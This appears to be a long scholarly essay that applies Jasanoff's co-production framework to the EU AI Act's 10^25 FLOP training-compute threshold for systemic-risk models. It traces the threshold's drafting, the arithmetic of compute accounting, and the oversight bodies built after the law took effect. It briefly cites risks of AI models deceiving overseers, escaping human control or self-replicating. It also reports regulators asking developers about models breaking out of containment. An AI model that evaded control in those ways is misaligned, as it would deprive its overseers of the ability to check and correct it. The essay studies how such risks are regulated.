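# Co-production and AI risk categories: Jasanoff's framework applied to the EU's compute threshold

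## What co-production means and what the AI Act's threshold says

Co-production is the idea that a society's knowledge of the world and its way of ordering itself take shape together, each supporting the other. It comes from science and technology studies, the academic field that examines how people make scientific knowledge and technology and how both affect society. Sheila Jasanoff, a professor at Harvard University, gave the idea its standard statement in *States of Knowledge* (2004), an essay collection she edited and for which she wrote the first two chapters. Scholars have since used the idea to study climate science, wildlife conservation and the regulation of biotechnology. It suits legal categories of risk well because a legislator who writes such a category has to state what kind of thing exists and what people owe one another because of it.

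The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, contains such a category: "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs to it if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The nearest published co-productionist study of EU policy on AI appears to be Frahm and Schiølin's *Toward an 'Ever Closer Union'* (2023), which concerns ethics guidelines and does not discuss the threshold. A co-productionist reading of the threshold therefore has to start from Jasanoff's own texts and the wording of the law.

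### The definition, and why Jasanoff calls it an idiom

Jasanoff defines co-production as the idea that how people understand and depict the world, society as well as nature, is "inseparable from the ways in which we choose to live in it". Knowledge needs social supports, such as institutions that vouch for it and conventions about whose claims to trust, and society cannot function without knowledge.

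Co-production excludes explanations in which facts about nature determine what institutions must do, and those in which scientific findings merely reflect the interests of whoever produced them. Jasanoff is wary even of the phrase "social construction", because it gives the social side causal priority and lets the analyst treat "interests" or "the state" as needing no explanation, when interests also have a history. If this argument is applied to the compute threshold, which Jasanoff does not discuss, an account in which the science of AI alone determined the figure of 10^25 is inadequate. An account in which lobbying determined it is also inadequate if it assumes that companies knew what they wanted before anyone had drawn up the category.

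Jasanoff calls co-production an idiom, meaning a way of interpreting complex events, rather than a theory, which in her sense would claim lawlike consistency and predictive power. Co-production has no law that a given type of knowledge leads to a given type of institution, and she thinks it calls for illustration rather than proof. She claims only that an analyst who has found deep regularities in a political culture can at least imagine how it might change.

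Because co-production is an idiom, no single observation could refute it, so a reader has to judge each application by whether it explains something that a simpler account leaves out. An analyst who reports only that science and politics were "intertwined" in Brussels has not met that standard. Jasanoff recognizes the problem, and asks whether the idea amounts to more than the line from a children's song in which everything hangs together because it is all one piece.

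### How co-production happens

Research in this idiom falls into two strands. The constitutive strand concerns how new objects come to exist for science and law, which includes how people notice something, name it, distinguish it from similar things and keep the description stable until it seems part of a reality outside politics. Jasanoff starts with the French scholar Bruno Latour because he treated the boundary between nature and society as a human product. One example is Dolly, the sheep that researchers near Edinburgh cloned in the 1990s. She was a deliberate genetic copy of another animal, and heads of government reacted to her within days. Yet she spent her short life classed as a farm animal, a product of ordinary husbandry, which law and custom already covered.

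In the interactional strand, scholars study how people settle conflicts over knowledge once they have divided the world into science and politics. One of Jasanoff's examples, from the historian William Storey's work on colonial Mauritius, is a conflict over money and power that changed both the sugar cane people grew and the expertise used to judge it. Small planters there grew Uba, a heavy, low-sucrose cane, and did well because the factories paid by weight. In 1937 the factories announced that they would pay 15 per cent less for Uba. The planters rioted and the island's economy stopped. The British government ended the dispute by giving them new hybrid canes that yielded well. It later set up a board to arbitrate between planters and millers, and the board used chemical analysis of the canes to strengthen the case for lower payments.

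In the case of the AI Act, the constitutive strand is about how "a model with systemic risk" became something officials can count and list, and the interactional strand is about how companies, regulators and scientists argue over which models belong on the list.

Jasanoff also names four means by which co-production usually occurs, which she calls ordering instruments. People make identities, institutions, discourses and representations.

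Charis Thompson's chapter on the African elephant illustrates the making of identities. African governments at first had to accept a scientific description of the elephant as simply endangered. Over successive rounds of international negotiation, they won recognition for an animal that people could both hunt and protect. In Jasanoff's summary, biology did not settle the matter, and the elephant moved from "endangered" to "manageable" as a pan-African identity emerged that could support different management in different places.

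Clark Miller uses climate to show how co-production shapes institutions. He describes how scientists and officials stopped treating climate as a sum of local weather problems and began to treat it as one global system. That change became the rationale for global bodies with both scientific and political authority, which then produced more knowledge about climate as a global system.

Discourses are ways of speaking, often borrowed from one setting and adapted for another. Michael Lynch studied the cross-examination of forensic DNA experts in American courts and found that a witness's standing as an expert depends on everyday talk, including a review of the witness's résumé. The court uses ordinary words to draw the line between science and common sense in each case.

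Representations are the measures, maps and images that stand for something else. In John Carson's comparison of intelligence testing in early twentieth-century France and the United States, each country's measure of the mind fitted its understanding of equality. The French assessed merit through a standardised, state-run school system. Americans, who publicly rejected hierarchies of merit and had decentralised schools, came to rely on privately administered numerical tests.

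These headings overlap, and Jasanoff cites several of the chapters under more than one. They work best as a list of places to look.

### The other meaning of the word

In Future Earth's July 2014 interview *To be inclusive, you need more voices*, Jasanoff distinguished strong co-production from weak. In the strong kind, which is her own sense of the term, people build a picture of the world as it is and, at the same time, a picture of the world as they want it to be. She said this happens whether anyone likes it or not. Many people use "co-production" in the weak sense, to mean researchers, officials, companies and affected citizens making a policy or a study together. They use it as a strategy, hoping for a more robust result that people will accept because they helped make it. Jasanoff jokingly called this "Miramax co-production", after the list of contributors at the end of a film.

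Jasanoff's example was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for the world's governments. By creating it, governments made climate a common global object and also made a claim about who should be responsible for it. In 1991 Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, writing in New Delhi, objected to an accounting that treated every molecule of carbon as equal and so left out what the emissions were for. They wanted to separate the "subsistence emissions" of a rice farmer from the "luxury emissions" of a household's third car. Their terms attached a moral value to a physical unit, and showed that counting all carbon equally was already a moral choice.

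The first way an analysis of the AI Act can go wrong is by confusing the two senses of co-production, which is easy to do because the Act provides for wide consultation. Under recital 111, the Commission's AI Office should engage with scientists, industry, civil society and other experts when thresholds come up for adjustment. The recital is one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it. The Code of Practice of 2025, a voluntary document on how companies can meet their duties, also came out of wide consultation. An analyst could call the category "co-produced" because so many people took part, but the number of participants doesn't matter in Jasanoff's sense of the word. A threshold chosen by a single official would raise the same questions about the assumptions behind it and whom it empowered.

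### Fourteen days

Jasanoff discusses a number that, like the compute threshold, sorts entities for legal purposes. In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed allowing research on human embryos only up to 14 days of development. Parliament adopted the limit in 1990. At about that age the primitive streak appears, a thickened line of cells that makes it possible to tell the embryo's left from its right and its front from its back. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Background briefing 14 day rule Ethical considerations*, the committee considered both sentience (the ability to feel pain) and individuation (the point at which a definite individual is thought to emerge).

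Jasanoff's *In the democracies of DNA* (2005) describes Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research as an ontological line, a line between kinds of thing. She writes that, for all practical purposes, British law does not treat an embryo younger than 14 days as biologically continuous with developed human life. The limit thus both classified the embryo and determined what researchers could do with it. Germany and the United States drew different lines, though the biology was the same. German constitutional law gives the embryo full human dignity from the fusion of egg and sperm, so the Bundestag allowed scientists only to import stem cells that existed abroad before a cut-off date. President George W. Bush restricted federal funding to cell lines that predated August 2001.

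The Nuffield Council on Bioethics stresses that the Warnock Committee did not think an embryo suddenly acquires moral status on day 14; the limit let some research proceed on a subject where people disagreed deeply. In a passage from her later book, quoted in Biopolitical Times' *Book Review*, Jasanoff likewise describes the question before the committee as at bottom a moral and even a legislative one, which it answered by forging a compromise. So the members knew they were bargaining, yet in practice the line still works as a statement about what an embryo is. An analyst has to distinguish between what people claim for a line when they draw it and what it later comes to mean in practice, since the original claim may be much weaker.

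The 14-day rule's later history also bears on any numerical limit. For decades the rule barely restricted researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for 14 days. In 2016 scientists reported that they had reached the limit, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Science, ethics and the 14 day rule for human embryo research* traces current doubts about the rule to that year. A year later a group of biologists named synthetic entities with embryo-like features, which might develop without ever passing through the stage at which the rule requires research to stop.

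Jasanoff calls acts of this kind "ontological surgery", and Frahm and Schiølin applied the phrase to EU policy on AI. They read a 2018 statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission. The group held that only human beings can be autonomous in the ethical sense, however sophisticated a machine may be. It concluded that humans must stay in control and looked to the EU's institutions to ensure this. Its definition of AI thus came with a claim about who should govern AI. The evidence is a close reading of one advisory document, so it can show how the EU's advisers framed AI but not what companies or engineers then did.

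### The category in the Act

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are calculations, such as additions or multiplications, on numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. The Act uses FLOP for a cumulative total, which is easily confused with FLOPS, a measure of a chip's speed in operations per second. A chip that performed 10^15 operations per second would take about 317 years to reach 10^25 operations, while ten thousand such chips running continuously would take under twelve days.

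Engineers often estimate the total for a language model by a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or fragments of words in its training text. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or just over 10^25 floating-point operations.

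The legal category rests on three definitions in Article 3. *Article 51* on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many kinds of downstream product. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping, before they reach the market. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Systemic risk is a risk specific to those capabilities that has a significant effect on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of products built on the model. This meaning has little to do with the one in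 finance, where systemic risk refers to one failure setting off others.

The AI Act does not define "significant generality". The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 partly fill this gap with two criteria. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), these are training compute of at least 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. A model can still qualify below the compute figure or fail to qualify above it.

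Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators are to establish using appropriate technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. It also belongs if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Compute is a proxy, a quantity that people measure because they think it tracks another that is harder to measure. The Act uses two proxies, with compute standing in for capability and capability for risk. An operation counts the same whatever the developer used it for, much as a molecule of carbon did in the accounting that Agarwal and Narain attacked.

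Some model is always the most advanced and necessarily matches itself, so the definition of high-impact capabilities gives the class a candidate member every year, however harmless that year's best models might be. The compute threshold, however, stays at 10^25 while the frontier moves, so a model that was exceptional when it crossed the threshold remains above it after dozens of others have done the same. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, describes the class as one for the most advanced models of the time, whose membership may change with the state of the art and with "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models". This last point is close to Jasanoff's position, because it makes a model's status as a systemic risk depend partly on what society has become used to.

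The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure. A provider, the Act's word for the company that puts the model on the market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. With the notification, it may argue that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject arguments that lack sufficient support. Unlike the 14-day rule on embryo research, the threshold forbids nothing and lets providers contest the classification.

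The Commission can also designate a model without relying on the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a panel of independent scientists, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* first lists parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and, again, training compute. The list adopted in 2024 also included the kinds of input and output a model handles, its results on capability tests, and its reach. A model was presumed to have a high impact on the market if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A provider can ask for reassessment from six months after designation if it gives new and detailed reasons. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of models classed as posing systemic risk, and it may change the Annex XIII criteria.

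Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. It does so by delegated act, a form of secondary law that does not require Parliament and the member states to pass new legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. The European Union amended the Act in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the official consolidation of 27 July 2026 marks no change to Article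 51 or Article 52, and the threshold in it is still 10^25.

### What an analyst has to find out

A co-productionist analysis of this text starts with the knowledge behind it. Someone chose to count operations, although the Act's annex offers users, parameters and test results as alternatives. Recital 111, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires thresholds to be "strong predictors" of generality, capability and risk, so there should be evidence that compute predicts all three, or a record of people assuming that it does. An analyst would ask who supplied that evidence and who had the standing to judge it good enough.

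The analyst also needs to know what social order the category served. The Act lets the Commission classify models, requires providers to report on themselves, and exempts providers below the threshold from the extra duties unless the Commission designates their model. Someone wanted this arrangement, or at least accepted it, for reasons that may have had little to do with how compute is calculated.

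The hardest thing to establish is how the knowledge and the order then affected each other. The evidence has to show that companies and scientists measure, report or build things differently because the category exists, and that what they learn changes the category or the way officials apply it. If the record shows influence in only one direction, the analyst has found experts advising legislators, or legislators steering experts, but has not yet shown co-production.

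## Tracing how the 10^25 threshold was made

Few documents record how the AI Act's compute threshold was made. In July 2023 a group of researchers suggested such a threshold as one way to define dangerous AI models for regulators, and in December the EU's negotiators agreed to put one into the Act. An analyst can read the documents in date order to see what the researchers supplied and what the lawmakers needed. But the drafts that lowered the figure from 10^26 to 10^25 contain no reason for the change.

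### How "frontier AI" came to mean dangerous AI

In 2018, "frontier AI" meant advanced research. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on the history of the phrase, traces it to news reports from that year, quite a few of them Chinese, in which it had no association with danger.

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models are trained on broad data, and people can adapt them to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and escaping human control. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and think-tank researchers.

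The new meaning spread within weeks. Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". By September the British government had renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce and adopted the researchers' definition almost word for word. Jack Stilgoe, a British advocate of responsible AI, objected that OpenAI had coined the term and that the government was letting industry set the agenda. As Making Science Public shows, the phrase is older, but its association with danger was new. In Jasanoff's terms, people were making a discourse, by using a word for the leading edge of research to make a claim about public safety, and an identity, as four companies presented themselves as the developers to whom the word applied.

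A regulator needs to know before training starts whether a planned model falls under the rules, and in 2023 nobody could reliably predict which models would turn out dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues therefore listed several possible tests in an appendix, but made no definite recommendation. One test would cover any foundation model trained with more than, for example, 10^26 FLOP, which they thought would cost about $100 million or more. They liked this test because it was simple and objective, and its result would be known in advance. They added that a developer who could afford so much computing could probably afford to comply. This last point is about companies, so the technical proposal included an assumption about who should bear the burden of regulation from the start.

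The 10^26 figure was also not a measured point at which models become dangerous. The paper's appendix acknowledges that no broadly capable model yet appeared to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Some of its authors would have defined the frontier by novelty instead, for example as models trained with more compute than any already deployed.

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which applied to "dual-use foundation models". According to Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, in a collection of essays for Aspen Digital on legal definitions of AI, the order defined these models by their performance at dangerous tasks, and tied reporting duties to 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Its examples were weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The July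 paper has the same phrase with "and" in place of "or", so the order's drafters very probably drew on the paper or a common source. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### The negotiations in Brussels

The EU had a different problem because its original 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, and ChatGPT, released in late 2022, had no single purpose. In October 2023 Spain, which then chaired the Council of member states, proposed a system of tiers. European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies, describes transparency duties for all foundation models and further duties for "very capable" ones. Lawmakers then needed a way to tell which models were very capable. Google (2023) argued in a lobbying paper that computing power,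 training data and user numbers were all unsuitable criteria.

Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* reports that Parliament gave up its plan for rules covering every foundation model in favour of tiers. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules and backed a code of conduct. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes their reversal to pressure from domestic AI companies. The Commission answered with a compromise that kept the tiers and weakened the duties.

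Two drafts show how the text then changed. The first is the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note from the Spanish presidency to the member states' ambassadors. The second is a leaked *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), in a file dated eight days later.

| Provision | 28 November 2023 | 6 December 2023 |
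|---|---|---|
| Training compute above which the law presumes high-impact capabilities | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP, now "cumulative" |
| 10,000 registered business users in the EU | A second presumption, of significant market impact | No longer in the article |
| Duty to evaluate the model by standardised protocols | All general-purpose models | Only models with systemic risk |
| Harms named in the definition of systemic risk | Harm to products, capital, services and society, including national security and public health | Harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society |
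| How the Commission may change the threshold | Implementing acts | Delegated acts |

The figure of 10,000 business users has a precedent in the EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022, which regulates the largest online platforms and uses the same number to help identify "gatekeepers". The drafters thus had a measure familiar to competition lawyers as well as compute, which was familiar to AI researchers, and in December they kept only compute as an automatic trigger. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), relying on a report by the news site Euractiv, lists business users among the criteria in a new annex.

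The record offers an explanation for the change from implementing to delegated acts. Implementing acts give member states more say, and the presidency told the ambassadors that it would insist on them but might have to concede some to Parliament. The classification articles do not explain the tenfold cut in the threshold.

Negotiators provisionally settled the rules on models in a 22-hour session on 6 and 7 December, staying close to the Commission's compromise, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe's co-legislators are pulling out*. Commission officials briefed journalists on the Monday after the final deal. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* reports that they said the criterion was meant to include important generative models, but that lawmakers had not discussed whether it applied to any existing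 model. TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time* adds that an official pointed to the scientific literature for figures on the most modern models. This explains why someone might pick a number near 10^25, but not why the presidency's text had 10^26 a week earlier.

The drafts don't establish why the EU lowered the threshold between November and December. The November figure matched the American order, so the EU may have first copied Washington and then wanted a stricter rule. But the December draft also freed every model below the threshold from the duty to evaluate, so negotiators may have accepted a lower threshold in exchange for lighter duties beneath it. Only negotiators' notes or interviews could decide between these explanations, and until an analyst has them, the chronology should list the reason as unknown.

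Influence between research and politics ran in both directions. The law did not simply follow a research finding that compute predicts danger, although the dates would allow it. The researchers had offered their number as an example, and the EU's figure fell by a factor of ten in eight days without either draft citing a new measurement. Nor did politics dictate the science. Google opposed any compute criterion and lost, but negotiators could write a threshold in FLOP only because engineers already planned their training runs in that unit and had studied how performance rises with it.

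In a single recital, the December draft combines the dangers frontier researchers had raised with the EU's own concern with rights to form a European risk category. It refers to "international approaches" that had identified chemical and biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control and self-replicating models as risks. It also lists bias, disinformation and threats to privacy, which had little place in the American order's definition.

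### Which operations count

The 6 in the rule of thumb for training compute reflects the work done on each token. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The rule suits a standard dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token. If the model of 100 billion parameters described earlier had trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 17 trillion, its total would have been

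6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

Training the model on another 2 trillion tokens, about 13 per cent more data, brings its total to 1.02 × 10^25 floating-point operations and puts it in the systemic-risk class, although researchers have found no jump in capability at that point.

The cost of reaching the threshold was also uncertain. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (March 2024), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated it for Nvidia's H100 chip, assuming that each chip would do 8 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour. On those assumptions, 10^25 operations take 3.47 million chip-hours and cost $6.9 million, or $10.4 million with an allowance for failures. With the same allowance, 10^26 operations cost $104 million. The European Commission has put the cost of reaching 10^25 at tens of millions of euros. On either estimate, the threshold was a weaker sign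 that a company could afford compliance than the $100 million version of July 2023.

Experts estimating from outside the companies also disagreed about which developers the law would cover. On the day of the deal, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) called 10^25 too high because, to his knowledge, only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and one or two other models exceeded it. Three months later, Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected, and guessed that France's Mistral had already crossed the threshold.

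The word "cumulative", which appeared in the December draft, made compute harder to count. Under Recital 111, the total covers the activities meant to improve a model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Pre-training is the long first run on a huge body of text, and fine-tuning is the shorter training that follows. Synthetic data is training material generated by another model.

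This rule alone can change a model's legal class. Suppose that 1.5 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in the example came from another model with 400 billion parameters. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so producing them took 2 × 4 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^12, or 1.2 × 10^24 operations. Added to the 9 × 10^24 for pre-training, that makes 1.02 × 10^25, so the model is over the threshold only if the developer counts the compute used to generate synthetic data.

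In *Training Compute Thresholds*, the fullest defence of such thresholds, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for counting only pre-training compute. They write that the research linking compute to performance measures pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent. The most they knew of for a general-purpose model was 14 per cent. Downstream companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, which makes a running total impractical. But they cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Their figures therefore also support a different complaint, that even a complete count of compute gives these improvements too little weight.

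The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 apply compute to two further questions, the first of which is whether a model is general-purpose at all. Lenhart and colleagues reproduce the reasoning behind the figure of 10^23 FLOP, which is roughly the compute developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. A recital of the December 2023 draft had already used a billion parameters as the benchmark for generality, so the Commission had converted an existing benchmark from parameters into compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that the consultation draft had suggested 10^22 FLOP.

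The guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that if the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model with high-impact capabilities, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that officials will base enforcement on them.

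By then the law had made some scientific questions about compute pressing, because a legal duty depended on the answers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's own research centre and published in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies*, examines how to measure cumulative compute. Lennart Heim, who had defended thresholds the year before, was one of its four authors. The study compares calculating the total from parameters and data, as above, with calculating it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. It also identifies a need for standard methods and examines how an outsider could verify a declared total or detect an undeclared training run.

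### Compute as a stand-in for risk

Heim and Koessler defend compute as an initial filter. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it without learning trade secrets. A company that cuts compute to escape the law usually ends up with a weaker model. They argue that crossing the threshold should alert the regulator and oblige the developer to test the model, and that the required safeguards should depend on the test results. They call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for large-scale harm, but better measures, such as capability tests, are harder to carry out and mostly come too late to serve as a first filter.

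Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, disputed in 2024 that training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she neglected the modest function a threshold is meant to serve. Hooker is also listed as an author of the July 2023 paper that suggested a threshold of 10^26, although, according to the paper, being listed does not imply agreement with every claim. The dispute suggests that lawmakers in 2023 were not merely writing down a scientific consensus.

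The two sides disagree largely because they are examining different steps between compute and harm. Researchers have good evidence that more compute lowers a model's prediction error on its training task. But Anderljung and colleagues themselves warned that this error is an unreliable guide to performance on any particular task, and harm also depends on who uses the model and for what. Some of the harms in the Act's definition hardly depend on scale. Lenhart and colleagues report the argument that misinformation, bias and privacy violations arise in general-purpose models of every size. Compute is therefore more defensible as a filter for the dangers the frontier researchers raised than for the rights concerns the EU added.

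Developments since 2024 have supported Hooker's warning about obsolescence. According to a comment that Pinsent Masons quoted in 2025, many models had probably passed the threshold, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, estimates that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year. If that rate held for the three years from December 2023, a developer could now match a 10^25 model of that time with about 3.7 × 10^23 operations, well below the threshold. Meanwhile, Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about four times a year, which would make training runs 64 times larger over the same period. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months.

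Developers have also shifted computing from training to use. Newer models can use more computation before they answer, which improves the result without adding to the training total. But if a developer trains another model on those answers, the computation that produced them counts toward that model's total as synthetic data generation. Whether a calculation falls within the legal measure therefore depends on what someone does with its output.

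It is not obvious whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, because the same amount of compute now produces a more capable model. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it, such as evidence that the models it covers pose little risk, or the growing number of small companies it would burden. The choice returns to the disagreement among the researchers of July 2023 over whether the frontier is defined by danger or by novelty. The European Commission has said it may update the figure so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models", which defines the frontier by novelty and favours a higher threshold. Raising it would release some models from the presumption even if they were more capable than the ones that worried lawmakers in 2023.

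## Tracing what the category changed once it was law

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The EU now has a scientific panel, a team of model evaluators and a code of practice, and it may soon open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. The next step in a co-productionist analysis is to find out which of these changes the systemic-risk category helped bring about.

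The main error to avoid is crediting the category with every change that came after it became law. AI models became far more capable over the same period, and governments and companies would have reacted to that under any law. To attribute a change to the category, an analyst needs a record of someone acting because of it, and preferably a similar case in which the category was absent. The analyst can use Jasanoff's four ordering instruments (institutions, identities, discourses and representations) as a guide to where to look.

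### Institutions

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has new powers to demand documents, evaluate a model and obtain access to it, order corrective measures and impose fines. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business news report, lists these powers by article. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, and the unit that uses these powers had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

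The Office's existence is weak evidence of the category's influence, because the Commission created it in early 2024, before the Act was in force, and it also polices banned uses of AI. Its power to evaluate models for systemic risk is better evidence, because that work depends on there being a class of models with such risks.

The scientific panel is tied even more closely to the category, since one of its jobs is to alert the Commission to risky models that the compute threshold may have missed. The Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026, ten months after the duties began. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members have since October supplied some of the questions in the AI Office's formal information requests to the two companies under scrutiny, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked the companies about every case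 in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that companies can be fined just for refusing such a request.

In this case scientists' questions became legal demands, which is half of what co-production requires. The answers would also have to change how officials classify models. An analyst should therefore look for the panel's first formal alert and check whether it leads the Commission to designate a model.

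### Identities

The systemic-risk class affects what kind of provider a company is in law. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence, without making money from it, are exempt from some of the Act's duties. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. An open-source developer above the threshold therefore has more in common legally with OpenAI than with other open-source developers. This is a new legal label, but an analyst would need evidence that such developers now describe or organise themselves differently to show that they have a new identity.

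The Code of Practice also assigns roles inside companies. Its eighth commitment requires signatories to divide responsibility for systemic risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study that the European Commission published in October, notes that these measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. The drafters adapted an existing way of running a company, so an AI company may have a risk owner because of the Code or because a manager brought the practice from another industry. Dated organisation charts would help to tell which.

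The process of deciding who counts as an evaluator is better documented. On 15 July 2026 the AI Office presented a draft system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and their independence, which it defined as freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, experts from 19 organisations attended. The Office had chosen them partly for their experience in evaluating such models and partly for their "quality of thought leadership". People who already evaluated these models therefore helped to write the criteria for evaluators. The Office says its views may change as the field develops, which could change the list of accepted evaluators.

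Some of the new roles have little to do with the threshold. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Act's Advisory Forum elected two co-chairs in November, one to represent commercial views and the other non-commercial views. Here an institution is clearly sorting people into identities, but the Forum advises on the whole Act and would exist even if Parliament had never adopted a compute threshold.

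### The EU's own identity

Frahm and Schiølin apply the same idea to the EU itself. They analyse a 2018 statement on AI by the European Group on Ethics, which grew out of a group of biotechnology advisers that the Commission set up in 1991. For decades the EU had justified its authority mainly through the common market, by setting technical standards that were supposed to be neutral. Frahm and Schiølin argue that AI ethics offered a different justification. By treating human autonomy and dignity as European values, the group presented the EU's institutions as their natural guardians, and so helped define the EU as a political authority.

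They write that this reasoning continues in the proposals for the AI Act, which refer to a "human-centered" approach. Their claim only partly applies to the later rules on models. The EU gained authority, because the Commission supervises general-purpose models directly, while national authorities handle much of the rest of the Act. National governments have also been slow. By March 2026, only eight member states had reportedly told the Commission of their single contact points for market surveillance.

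The justification for that authority looks different. A count of operations involves no appeal to dignity, and it resembles the technical standards that Frahm and Schiølin contrast with ethics. The same ethics group has since moved in this direction. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement issued in November 2026, the group and the Commission's chief scientific advisers argued that Europe must be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop them. Fundamental rights and human agency still appear in the statement, but much of its case for European authority rests on being able to test models. This shift is inferred from two documents eight years apart, and the comparison does not show that the threshold caused it. The incidents of 2026 could explain it just as well.

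### Discourses: from systemic risk to four named risks

The Act's definition of systemic risk is broad enough to cover harm to fundamental rights or to "the society as a whole". No laboratory can test a model for harm to society as a whole, so the Code of Practice turned the definition into dangers that evaluators could look for. *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), attributes the Code's text to independent experts.

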